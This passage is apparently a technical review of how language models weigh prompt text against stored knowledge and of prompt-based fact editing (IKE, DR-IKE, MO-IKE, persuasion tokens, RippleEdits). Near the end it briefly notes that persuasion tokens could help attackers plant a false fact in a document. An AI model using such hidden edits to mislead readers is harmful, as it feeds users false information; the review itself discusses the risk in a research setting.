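Weak copying and excessive stored knowledge fit cases where a model has the right text in its prompt and does not use it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* uses them to explain the opposite failure, in which irrelevant text suppresses a correct stored answer. They cannot explain that failure, because both would make the stored answer more likely.

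### What pre-training teaches

The balance between copying and recall comes from training, so changing the training data should change it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* by training small eight-layer models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birthplace, university and subject of study.

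The researchers regularly tested whether the model could recall facts about these people, whether it could use a paragraph about someone new, and which source it followed when a paragraph contradicted what it had learned. They changed one property of the data at a time, so they could draw causal conclusions about these small models.

#### Repetition within a document

When each fact appeared only once in a document, the model learned to recall facts but not to use a paragraph in the prompt. In another version, each document contained two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in random order. The model had to predict the first mention of a fact from memory, but could also use that mention to predict the second. Models trained on these documents learned to use the prompt first and to recall facts later.

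But the models then followed the prompt in nearly every conflict with their training knowledge, even on facts they had learned very well. Copying from the prompt had always worked in training, so training never discouraged it.

#### Some inconsistency

Kim and colleagues next altered 1% of the facts in the first paragraphs and left the later paragraphs correct, so copying could be right at most 99% of the time. Early in training, the model still tended to follow the prompt, but once its recall became more reliable than copying, it increasingly gave its stored answers instead.

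This also made the model worse at using paragraphs about people it had never seen, for whom it had no stored answers. By the end of training, it got only 31.5% of questions about them right. Its attention had moved from the paragraph to the person's name. The researchers suspect that it gradually lost the ability to use the prompt because it seldom needed to. This could be one cause of failures like GPT-J's with the occupations of unfamiliar people.

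#### Common and rare facts

In ordinary text, a few subjects appear very often and most appear rarely. To imitate this, the researchers made each person's frequency inversely proportional to their rank, so the most common person appeared ten times as often as the tenth most common. The table shows how well the final models used paragraphs about new people.

| Altered facts | All people equally common | Mostly rare people |
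|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

The model still needed the prompt for facts about rare people. When the prompt conflicted with its stored knowledge, it now tended to give the stored answer for the most common people and the prompt's answer for the rarest. This reproduces the popularity effect found in much larger models. Skewed frequencies alone did not produce the effect. Without any altered facts, the model relied on the prompt even when it was confident of its stored answer.

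Kim and colleagues warn that cleaning training data too thoroughly could make models worse at combining training knowledge with information in the prompt. Removing duplicate documents would not necessarily have this effect, because it leaves repetition within each document. Removing inconsistencies or making all subjects equally common is a more direct risk.

#### Do real models develop in the same way?

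The researchers found the same pattern in saved versions of Pythia from different points in its pre-training. Pythia learned to use the prompt before it learned to recall facts, and its preference in conflicts moved from the prompt towards stored knowledge. By the end of pre-training, the model with 6.9 billion parameters gave the stored answer in 86.8% of conflicts and the prompt's answer in 5.3%. Smaller Pythia models preferred stored answers less strongly, as in the T5 results.

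Unlike the small model trained on data in which each person appeared equally often, Pythia remained good at using information in the prompt about new subjects. The experiments predict this for data with many rare subjects, but the evidence is correlational. The researchers didn't retrain Pythia on different data, so other changes during its training could have produced the same pattern.

### Facts that change

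*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025), a paper based on a keynote lecture, summarises work by Marjanović and colleagues that compared facts that never change, facts that change over time and disputed facts. Contradictory text had the greatest influence on models' answers about facts that never change, and changeability predicted resistance to the prompt better than popularity did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if uncertain knowledge gave way to the prompt, because training texts disagree about facts that change over time.

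This is inconvenient for knowledge editing, since the facts that most need updating are those that change. But part of the result may come from how the researchers measured influence. They used a version of the persuasion score of Du and colleagues, which measures how far a text shifts the model's answers. If a text makes the model certain of a new answer, the score under the original formula is the natural logarithm of 1 divided by that answer's earlier probability. If that probability was 1%, as it might be for a fixed fact, the score is 4.6. If it was 25%, because some training texts already gave the new answer, the score is only 1.4. The model gives the new answer in both cases, so a lower score does not necessarily mean an edit would fail. A better test would state a recent change, such as a new head of government, and count how often models give the new name.

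Augenstein also cautions that artificial tests exaggerate conflicts. In a collection of real claims and retrieved evidence, direct contradictions were rare, and models departed from the evidence less often than artificial tests had suggested. But the collection was built for checking claims, and people who edit a fact through a prompt create a contradiction on purpose.

### What instruction tuning changes

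After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of instructions and good responses. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that this instruction tuning made models follow the prompt more closely at first, then less closely. While they tuned Llama2-7B on a dataset called TULU, its average rate of following false contexts rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%, though its scores on standard tests continued to improve. The same rise and fall occurred with Pythia and Mistral, and with two other instruction datasets.

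The researchers tested several explanations by removing examples from a dataset called Alpaca:

- **New facts learned in tuning:** they removed all examples that mentioned countries or capitals and tested the model on false capitals. The decline remained.
- **Too few examples with a context:** they kept only the roughly 30% of examples that included one. The decline remained.
- **Contexts that the model did not need:** they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the context. The decline almost disappeared.

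The last result points to the cause. Suppose one training example states that Emmy played the violin and another states that Einstein did, each followed by a question about which instrument the person played. The model needs the context to answer for Emmy, but may have already learned the answer for Einstein. If it initially gives "violin" a probability of 5% for Emmy and 60% for Einstein, the training losses (the negative logarithms of these probabilities) are 3.0 and 0.5. Emmy's example has the larger loss, so training mostly strengthens the use of context. Later the probabilities might be 95% and 90%, with losses of 0.05 and 0.11. Einstein's example now has more influence, and the model can improve on it by relying more on what it learned earlier.

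Goyal and colleagues proved that this reversal occurs in a one-layer model under certain assumptions. They also found that attention to the context rose and then fell in Llama2-7B, but they do not claim that this caused the change in the model's answers. The filtering experiments are stronger evidence because they changed the training data.

#### Later tests

Later studies differ on whether a tuned model follows its context more or less than the pre-trained one does. The table shows context-following rates from two of these studies.

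| Study and type of context | Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | 5.3% | 77.7% |
| Kim and colleagues | Olmo-7B | 38.9% | 71.6% |
| Pandere and colleagues, one sentence | Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% |
| Pandere and colleagues, one sentence | Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% |
| Pandere and colleagues, one sentence | Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% |
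| Pandere and colleagues, passage | Llama-3.2-3B | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Pandere and colleagues, passage | Qwen-2.5-3B | 100% | 87.8% |
| Pandere and colleagues, passage | Gemma-3-4B | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Kim and colleagues' results are compatible with Goyal and colleagues'. Both groups used TULU, but Kim and colleagues tested the models only before and after tuning, so they could not have seen a peak in between. In Goyal and colleagues' example, Llama2-7B also finished slightly above where it started.

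The decrease that Pandere and colleagues found is harder to reconcile with these results. The form of their prompts may be one reason. Each prompt gave a false sentence, such as one saying that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then repeated it without its last word. A pre-trained model tends to complete the repetition, whatever it has learned about Messi. Another possible reason is that the tuned models had gone through their developers' full training, which usually involves much more than one instruction dataset. No study has yet separated these two factors.

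In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and also found that models followed the context less after tuning. For each false statement, they asked the models two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one. They counted a model as following the context only if it rejected the true answer and accepted the false one. Larger models also tended to follow the context less.

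The format of a conversation may contribute to the decline. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that tuned models became worse at using information from the user when the prompt was in the standard chat format. They also found that few examples in three instruction datasets depended on such information, and they suspect that models therefore learn to give the user's words less weight. But Pandere and colleagues found a decline without using the chat format, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

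Tuning seems to change the strength of existing heads more than it creates new ones. Pandere and colleagues ranked the heads that most affected conflicts before and after tuning, and eight or nine of the top ten were the same. Kim and colleagues found that the balance between the prompt and stored answers can also change quickly. They trained one of their small models for 500 more steps on 1,000 people. Training on consistent paragraphs made it rely more on the prompt, while adding altered facts made a model that had always followed the prompt rely more on its stored answers.

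The results for passages matter most for prompt editing. After tuning, the three small models accepted a false fact in 22% to 37% of cases when it appeared in one short sentence, but in 88% to 99% when a passage gave supporting details. The models would probably reject a true update just as often if it were stated as briefly, because they have no way to tell it from a false one. The large chat models in Jeripity Venkata's study accepted single sentences far more often, so the problem may be limited to small models or to prompts outside the chat format. With a small model, it is safer to write an edit as a short passage than as a single sentence.

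## How is a fact edited through a prompt, and how well does it work?

The simplest prompt edit is a single sentence that states the new fact. Zheng and colleagues' method, IKE, puts demonstrations before that sentence to show the model which questions the new fact should affect. On GPT-J, the sentence alone almost always changes the answer to the edited question. But it also changes many answers about other subjects, and much of the later work has tried to prevent this.

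### How IKE builds a prompt

Each demonstration states an invented new fact, followed by a prompt and its answer. There are three types:

- **Copy:** the prompt repeats the new fact word for word.
- **Update:** the prompt rewords the new fact and keeps the new answer.
- **Retain:** the prompt is about a different subject and keeps that subject's original answer.

A shortened prompt for London Bridge, with one demonstration of each type, could look like this:

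```
New Fact: Big Ben is located in Egypt. Prompt: Big Ben is located in Egypt.
New Fact: The Tower of London is located in Chile. Prompt: To see the Tower of London, one should travel to Chile.
New Fact: Buckingham Palace is located in Japan. Prompt: The British Museum is located in London.
New Fact: London Bridge is located in Arizona. Prompt: To cross London Bridge, one should travel to
```

The model has to complete the last line. The third line shows it that moving one London landmark leaves the others where they were.

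A full prompt has 32 demonstrations, or 16 for models that accept only 1,024 tokens. IKE builds it in five steps:

1. Use a sentence encoder, a small model that turns text into a vector, to encode the edit, including the old and new answers. Encode a large collection of other edits in the same way.
2. Pick the 32 edits whose vectors are most similar to that of the new edit, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them.
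3. Turn 4 of them into copy demonstrations, 12 into update demonstrations and 16 into retain demonstrations, and spread the types evenly through the prompt.
4. Put the demonstrations in order of similarity, with the most similar one last.
5. Add the new fact and the user's question.

Zheng and colleagues tested IKE on the first 2,000 records of CounterFact and took the demonstrations from the other 19,919. Each record contains an invented fact, rewordings of it, and neighbouring facts with their correct answers. Someone who wants to change one fact in a company's chatbot would rarely have such a collection and might have to write the demonstrations by hand.

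### Results on GPT-J and OPT-175B

The table compares IKE with the bare fact, meaning the new fact without demonstrations, on GPT-J and OPT-175B, an open model from Meta with 175 billion parameters. It also includes ROME, which edits the model's weights.

| Model and method | Edit success | Generality | Specificity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 | 22.0 |
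| GPT-J, bare fact | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 | 63.3 |
| GPT-J, IKE | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 | 89.6 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 | 91.5 |
| OPT-175B, unedited | 12.6 | 14.3 | 86.9 | 18.7 |
| OPT-175B, bare fact | 99.6 | 94.1 | 32.3 | 58.1 |
| OPT-175B, IKE | 100 | 98.8 | 85.1 | 94.1 |

Prompting with the bare fact lowered GPT-J's specificity by 45 points compared with the unedited model, while IKE lowered it by 6. On OPT-175B, the bare fact lowered specificity by 55 points and IKE by 2. So the larger model was more likely to apply a bare fact to the wrong subject, but the demonstrations also helped it more.

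Zheng and colleagues also report that IKE beats ROME by 30 points on specificity. They measure this by how far the correct answer about a neighbouring fact leads the new answer in probability, which averages 35.2 percentage points with IKE and 5.0 with ROME. ROME is slightly ahead on the usual specificity score.

In the unedited GPT-J, the correct neighbouring answer leads by only 7.4 points, so IKE does more than preserve what the model would have answered. The demonstrations seem to supply some of the answers. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2026) includes a complete IKE prompt that changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Most of its retain demonstrations end in "French", and two of them give French as the native language of Montesquieu. One of CounterFact's specificity questions for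 this edit asks for that same fact, so the model could copy the answer from the prompt.

A single example can't show how often prompts overlap with their test questions. But CounterFact chooses neighbours that share the old answer, and IKE chooses demonstrations from similar edits, so other prompts probably overlap too. IKE's specificity might be lower for neighbouring facts that the demonstrations don't mention.

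### What each type of demonstration contributes

Zheng and colleagues changed one part of the IKE prompt at a time and tested each version on GPT-J:

| Prompt | Edit success | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IKE, 32 demonstrations | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| 4 demonstrations | 99.6 | 83.5 | 67.5 |
| No copy demonstrations | 100 | 96.9 | 73.9 |
| No update demonstrations | 100 | 73.8 | 83.4 |
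| No retain demonstrations | 100 | 99.8 | 11.5 |
| Demonstrations chosen at random | 100 | 95.8 | 45.0 |
| Demonstrations in random order | 100 | 95.4 | 75.1 |

Without retain demonstrations, specificity was 11.5, compared with 37.9 for a prompt containing only the new fact. When retain demonstrations are missing, every example ends with the new answer, so the model learns to give that answer to whatever comes next. Without update demonstrations, the model applied the edit too narrowly and often missed reworded questions about the edited fact. Removing the copy demonstrations made little difference because GPT-J could already repeat a sentence.

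Choosing similar demonstrations mattered much more than ordering them. Choosing demonstrations at random lowered specificity by 32 points. This could be because the model learns best from closely related examples, or because related examples often contain the answers to the test questions.

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts are the same kind of question about different subjects. The researchers also used different questions about the same subject. For example, they checked whether "English" had become a more likely answer to other questions about Darrieux. They counted a failure if the new answer's probability on the edited question was less than 1.1 times its average probability on the other questions. ROME failed in 24.1% of cases, IKE in 1.7% and the bare fact in 1.0%. A prompt edit therefore rarely spreads to other facts about its subject. The main risk is that it spreads to the same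 kind of question about other subjects.

Prompt edits also erase less of the old fact than ROME does. The old answer lost more than half its probability in 50.5% of cases with IKE, 64.1% with the bare fact and 99.3% with ROME. This is useful when the old fact is still true of an earlier date. In another test, the researchers added a series of dated facts, such as the US presidents in 2010, 2017 and 2021, then asked about the earliest. With IKE, the right answer kept 88% of the probability it had after the first edit, compared with less than 0.1% with ROME. IKE had an advantage because the earliest fact was still in the prompt.

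All of these prompts state the fact in one short sentence. For 100 edits, the researchers instead used longer Wikipedia passages with the old answer replaced throughout. IKE scored 75 for generality and 73 for specificity, compared with 65 and 64 for the passage alone, so demonstrations still helped. However, IKE's generality was more than a fifth lower than with the one-sentence prompts.

### Ignoring the fact or applying it too widely

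A prompt edit can fail in two opposite ways. The model may ignore the new fact and still direct travellers to London, or it may apply the fact too widely and place Tower Bridge in Arizona as well. A prompt that more strongly favours the answer "Arizona" makes the first error less likely but the second more likely.

Both errors are common in small models. Wang and colleagues tested a prompt that introduces the new fact with "Imagine that". Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, preferred the new answer in only 55.3% of cases and the correct answer about neighbouring subjects in only 34.3%. For Qwen3-4B, a model from 2025, the figures were 91.0% and 31.3%, and with IKE they rose to 98.7% and 46.3%. Newer models may therefore fail less often at adopting an edit than at limiting it. However, there are no scores for the unedited models, so some of the wrong answers about neighbouring subjects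 may involve facts the models never learned.

The same pattern appears on zsRE, an older set of questions. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that IKE with Llama-2-7B reached 99.6% edit success and 99.2% generality on zsRE, but only 64.1% specificity.

CounterFact is a harsh test of specificity because the question about another subject comes immediately after the edit, often in nearly the same words. A model can easily apply the edit to the wrong subject. In an ordinary conversation, most questions would differ more from the edited fact, so we would expect fewer of these errors.

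### Why two studies disagree about the bare fact

Hernandez and colleagues, who developed REMEDI, also tested adding the fact alone to GPT-J's prompt, using the same dataset. They reported an edit success of 80.2 and a specificity of 100, whereas Zheng and colleagues reported 99.7 and 37.9. The REMEDI study's scores suggest that GPT-J often ignores a fact in the prompt but never applies it too widely, while Zheng and colleagues' scores suggest that it rarely ignores the fact but often applies it too widely.

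Much of the difference in edit success comes from the wording of the test. Zheng and colleagues stated the fact in the same words as the question, so GPT-J only had to repeat a sentence. Hernandez and colleagues stated it in one wording and asked about it in another. Their 80.2 is therefore closer to a generality score. Youssef and colleagues also tested GPT-J with a bare fact, which gives a third set of results:

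| Study | Same wording | Different wording | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| Youssef and colleagues | 95.9 | 87.9 | 53.4 |
| Hernandez and colleagues | not tested | 80.2 | 100 |

When we compare only tests with different wording, the gap between the two original studies shrinks from 19.5 points to 10.8. Three other differences may account for the rest, although nobody has tested them separately:

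- **The sentence:** Hernandez and colleagues took the new fact from CounterFact's rewordings, some of which are fragments, such as "Wiener schnitzel, from Japan". A model may not treat a fragment as a statement of fact.
- **The template:** Zheng and colleagues put the label "Prompt" before the question and probably "New Fact" before the edit. Youssef and colleagues seem to have used no labels, and found both lower edit success and higher specificity. Labels may make a model more likely to use the new fact for any question.
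- **The records:** the three studies used different parts of CounterFact, which probably matters least.

The two specificity scores measure different things. Even the unedited GPT-J scores only about 83 under CounterFact's usual rule, so adding a bare fact to the prompt could hardly score 100. Hernandez and colleagues say their score measures how often answers about other subjects change. They give 100 to every method that leaves the weights unchanged, even one that replaces the subject's name. This fits the earlier inference that they left the new fact out of the neighbouring prompts, though they do not say so in their paper.

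They also conclude from a score of 79.1 that ROME changes neighbouring facts about 21% of the time. But ROME scored almost the same (78.5) under the usual rule in the other study. If they used that rule for ROME too, most of the 21% are questions that GPT-J got wrong before any edit.

If the fact stays in the prompt, the relevant specificity scores are 37.9 and 53.4. The score of 100 applies only if a system removes the fact before every unrelated question. To do this, the system would have to recognise which questions are unrelated.

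### Learning which demonstrations to use

IKE chooses demonstrations by similarity, which doesn't guarantee that they help. Nafee, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization*, trained a retriever to choose them by their effect on the answer. Their method, DR-IKE, keeps IKE's copy and update demonstrations and selects only among the retain demonstrations.

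The retriever gives each candidate a score and converts the scores into probabilities. It adds candidates to the prompt one at a time, as long as their probability is above a threshold, σ. After each addition, the language model answers the edited question, and the retriever receives a reward:

r = +1 if the model gives the new answer, and −1 if it does not

Training makes choices that earn a positive reward more likely. If an added demonstration turns a right answer into a wrong one, the threshold also rises, so later prompts contain fewer retain demonstrations. The table includes Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the researchers could use only through Google's interface.

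| Model and method | Edit success | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IKE | 76% | 67% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, best half of retain demonstrations | 86% | 71% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DR-IKE | 89% | 81% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, IKE | 69% | 52% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, DR-IKE | 91% | 83% | 46% |

The paper's abstract reports that DR-IKE preserves accuracy on unrelated questions, but specificity fell by 10 or 11 points on both models. The middle row shows a better compromise, in which the researchers ranked the retain demonstrations with the trained retriever and always kept the top half. All three scores were better than IKE's. Adding the learned threshold raised edit success by another 3 points and generality by 10, but lowered specificity by 12. Llama was tested on only 100 edits, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

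#### Why the reward lowers specificity

A retain demonstration such as "The British Museum is located in London" puts the old answer into the prompt. This helps the model keep Tower Bridge in London, but it also makes the model a little more likely to answer "London" for London Bridge. If the retriever drops the demonstration, the edit succeeds more often and the reward goes up. The model may then place Tower Bridge in Arizona, but training doesn't include questions about Tower Bridge, so this error doesn't lower the reward.

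Wang and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, give an example in which DR-IKE removed every retain demonstration. The edit successfully changed the language of the Soviet animator Ivan Ivanov-Vano from Russian to French, but the model then also gave French as the language of Vladimir Smirnov.

### Rewarding specificity as well

To correct this, Wang and colleagues developed MO-IKE, published in August 2026. It builds a prompt through a series of decisions. At each step, the retriever takes the prompt so far as input and either adds a copy, update or retain demonstration or stops. MO-IKE therefore controls the mix and order of all three types, whereas DR-IKE controls only the retain demonstrations.

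The researchers begin with a constrained problem. The retriever should maximise edit success while keeping two costs below fixed limits: the share of reworded questions that the model gets wrong, and the share of neighbouring questions that it gets wrong. They then replace the limits with penalties in a single reward:

r = E − λ₁(1 − G) − λ₂(1 − S)

E, G and S are each 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, on the edited question, a reworded question and a neighbouring question. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the penalties, and the researchers use 1 for both. The reward then simplifies to

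r = E + G + S − 2

A prompt gets a reward of 1 if the model answers all three questions correctly, but 0 if the model gets the edit and its rewording right and then says Tower Bridge is in Arizona. If the reward measured only edit success, both prompts would get the same reward.

The researchers acknowledge that this version no longer guarantees that either drawback stays below a limit. A large gain in edit success could outweigh a loss of specificity.

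For each edit in training, the retriever builds a group of eight prompts. The researchers compare each prompt's reward with the average for its group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes choices that led to a positive A more likely and those that led to a negative A less likely. If all eight prompts get the same reward, the retriever learns nothing from that edit.

On Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over five training runs, MO-IKE scored higher than DR-IKE on edit success (91.1% vs. 87.1%) and specificity (63.4% vs. 41.0%), but slightly lower on generality (77.7% vs. 79.1%). On Mistral-7B, a retriever trained with Llama-3.2-3B scored about as well as one trained with Mistral. This could help people who can't train a retriever for every model.

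#### How much the penalties contribute

The paper also gives results from a single run, in which the researchers removed parts of the reward:

| Method on Llama-3.2-3B | Edit success | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 78.0% | 68.0% | 52.0% |
| DR-IKE | 85.0% | 77.0% | 34.7% |
| MO-IKE, reward for edit success only | 91.3% | 77.0% | 50.0% |
| MO-IKE, with penalty for rewordings | 92.0% | 79.0% | 52.0% |
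| MO-IKE, with penalty for neighbours | 86.0% | 71.0% | 57.7% |
| MO-IKE, with both penalties | 92.0% | 79.0% | 57.7% |

MO-IKE's specificity is 23 points higher than DR-IKE's, and two-thirds of that gain appeared before the researchers added any penalty. DR-IKE's low specificity therefore came from the combination of its reward and its design. Its retriever can change only the retain demonstrations, so its main way to raise edit success is to remove them. MO-IKE can also add other demonstrations or change the order, so the same reward lowers specificity less.

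Increasing the penalty for errors on neighbouring facts a hundredfold left specificity unchanged at 57.7%. This set of demonstrations may be unable to prevent the remaining errors.

The order of the demonstrations mattered more here than in the original IKE experiments. When Wang and colleagues shuffled them, edit success ranged from 77% to 91%. Stating the new fact two, four or eight times did not help, and edit success was between 77% and 79%.

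The Ivanov-Vano example shows that the order of demonstrations can decide an answer. IKE and MO-IKE used the same six demonstrations. IKE's prompt ended with two that contained "Russian", and the model answered "Russian". MO-IKE's ended with one that contained "French", and the model answered "French", though it still answered "Russian" for Smirnov. The retain demonstrations in this example falsely described Roger Vitrac and Christophe Moreau, both Frenchmen, as speakers of Russian. They may have helped by keeping the word "Russian" in the prompt, without teaching the model anything about which facts should stay the same.

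### Do the trained retrievers improve on IKE?

DR-IKE and MO-IKE both beat the version of IKE that their developers tested. But that version did much worse than IKE does in other studies. On CounterFact with Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| Method and study | Edit success | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKE, Nafee and colleagues | 75% | 69% | 78% |
| DR-IKE, Nafee and colleagues | 89% | 77% | 70% |
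| MO-IKE, Wang and colleagues | 96.0% | 88.3% | 60.0% |
| IKE, Youssef and colleagues | 100% | 98.8% | 73.8% |

In the last row, ordinary IKE scores higher than MO-IKE on all three measures. The differences between studies are even larger on zsRE. IKE's edit success there was 99.6% in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, 64% in the study by Wang and colleagues and 30% in the one by Nafee and colleagues, although the studies used different Llama models.

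Several things could explain this. Nafee and colleagues describe edit success as the model producing the new answer, which is harder than rating it above the old one. The models used with the trained retrievers had also been instruction-tuned, which can make a model less likely to accept a false statement. The prompts differed too. In the Ivanov-Vano example, each demonstration is a single statement rather than a "New Fact" paired with a "Prompt", so the demonstrations show less clearly how a new fact should affect the answer to a question.

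Comparisons within each study still show that the reward and the choice of demonstrations affect the balance between edit success and specificity. They do not show that a trained retriever is better than a well-built IKE prompt, which would require testing both on the same model with the same template and scoring rule.

Results are also much lower on more varied facts. On UniEdit, a collection of 311,000 edits from many subject areas, MO-IKE reached 51.3% edit success, 28.3% generality and 14.3% specificity with Llama-3.2-3B. The "Imagine that" prompt reached 81.7% edit success, but only 22.7% generality and 7.0% specificity. High scores on CounterFact therefore don't guarantee that a method will work on other kinds of facts.

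### Replacing the demonstrations with trained tokens

Youssef and colleagues found that a full IKE prompt averages 959 tokens per edit, nearly all of them used for demonstrations. In January 2026, they proposed replacing the demonstrations with persuasion tokens, which are new tokens placed directly before and after the new fact. These tokens don't correspond to any word. Training adjusts only their embeddings, the vectors that represent them when they enter the model.

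The aim is for the short prompt to have the same effect as the long one. For the edited question and its rewordings, training minimises

L = KL(P_short ‖ P_IKE)

where P_short and P_IKE are the model's probabilities for the next token after the short prompt and after the full IKE prompt. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in REMEDI's training. For neighbouring questions, the target is the model's output with no edit in the prompt. The researchers thus trained specificity directly, and did not copy IKE's errors on neighbouring facts.

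They trained the tokens on 800 CounterFact edits and tested them on 1,000 others. Edit success was at least 99.9% on all four models, and generality at least 98.4%. The table shows specificity:

| Model | Unedited | Bare fact | IKE | Persuasion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 82.7 | 53.4 | 76.5 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.5 | 36.7 | 73.8 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.4 | 49.4 | 84.4 | 88.6 |
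| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.8 | 38.6 | 81.7 | 85.8 |

Specificity was within about two points of the unedited model in every case. This is strong evidence that edits can have a high success rate without making the model worse on neighbouring facts. The scores are slightly inflated, because the researchers tried between one and ten tokens on each side of the fact and reported the best result for each measure.

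The prompts averaged 58 tokens, and each answer took 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.17 for IKE. Training took about 15.5 hours for Qwen2.5-7B, so the time saved over IKE would equal the training time after roughly 398,000 questions.

Models are more likely to mix up edits when a prompt contains several. With 100 other edits between the new fact and the question, Llama 3 still gave the new answer, but its specificity fell from about 90 to 75. Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 86 to 73. No single version of GPT-J did well on both edit success and specificity. With one token on each side, edit success was 99.9 and specificity was 70.3. With three, specificity was 81.0 but edit success was only 17.5.

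People who use a model only through a company's interface can't add persuasion tokens, because their embeddings have to be inside the model. A developer could train the tokens once and offer them to users, who would then need no demonstrations. Youssef and colleagues warn that this might also help attackers, who could hide a false fact in a document more easily if the edit takes only a few words.

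## Do prompt edits carry over to facts that depend on them?

Suppose a language model learned in training that Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain, but its prompt contains the new fact that he plays for Inter Miami. The model's answer about his league should then change from Ligue 1 to Major League Soccer, and its answer about his country of residence from France to the United States. The prompt mentions neither change, so the model has to combine the new fact with what it learned about Inter Miami in training. Its answers about his mother and his place of birth should stay the same.

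Cohen and colleagues used a similar example to introduce ripple effects, and in 2023 they built a benchmark called RippleEdits to measure them. It contains 2,000 facts that had recently changed in Wikidata and 2,000 false facts, half about randomly chosen subjects and half about subjects with very popular Wikipedia pages. For each edit, a program generated about 19 to 27 questions from hand-written templates and rules.

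The questions belong to six tests. The table applies them to an edit that gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Question after the edit | Answer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe |
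| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

The question about Messi's league is an example of compositionality I because it combines the edit with a fact about the new team. In compositionality II, the question starts from a different subject, here the record label that Prince founded.

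It isn't always clear what should follow from a false fact. Cohen and colleagues say that Prince's mother should stay the same after an edit gives him a new sibling, but they also describe a rule by which siblings share a mother. Under that rule, the edit could change who his mother is. A model may therefore lose points for a reasonable answer.

### Results of the "Imagine that" prompt

Cohen and colleagues compared weight editing with a simple prompt edit. For Messi, their template would give "Imagine that Inter Miami would have been the team of Lionel Messi", followed by the question. Unlike IKE, it includes no demonstrations. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, with this prompt.

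| Test | Recent facts | Random subjects | Popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 33.3 | 69.0 | 31.0 |
| Compositionality I | 100 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
| Compositionality II | 91.3 | 89.7 | 65.6 |
| Subject aliasing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 73.1 | 100 | 83.8 |
| Average | 82.8 | 90.3 | 77.7 |

GPT-3 is now several generations old, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. Its perfect scores on aliasing and preservation also raise the averages, which would be about 74, 86 and 67 without those two tests.

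The prompt edit still did better than changing the weights with ROME, by 29 points on LLaMA-7B and by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters). LLaMA scored 57.2 on logical generalization for popular subjects, much higher than GPT-3. In 100 responses from each model to questions of this type, GPT-3 declined to answer 49% of the time and LLaMA 28%.

The researchers also classified 200 wrong answers for each combination of model and method:

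| Model and method | Gave the old answer | Declined to answer | Gave another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, prompt edit | 11% | 71% | 18% |
| LLaMA, ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, prompt edit | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| GPT-NeoX, ROME | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-2, prompt edit | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| GPT-2, ROME | 27% | 31% | 42% |

When LLaMA failed after a prompt edit, it usually wrote something like "unknown" or "a mystery". It had stopped giving the old answer but did not work out the new one. GPT-2 gave the old answer about three times as often as LLaMA, which suggests the prompt had less effect on it.

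### Edits that the averages leave out

Cohen and colleagues scored an edit only if the model gave the new answer when asked directly about the edited fact. If a model still named Paris Saint-Germain as Messi's club despite the sentence about Inter Miami, its answer about his league did not count. They also left out questions that the model had answered incorrectly before the edit.

These rules make sense for studying ripple effects, since a fact the model never adopted can't affect others. But they also exclude cases where the model failed to use the fact in its prompt. For GPT-3, the averages cover only 822 of the 2,000 recent facts, 760 of the 1,000 random ones and 665 of the 1,000 popular ones. Failed edits may not be the only reason for these low numbers, because the averages for the weight-editing methods leave out similar shares of the facts.

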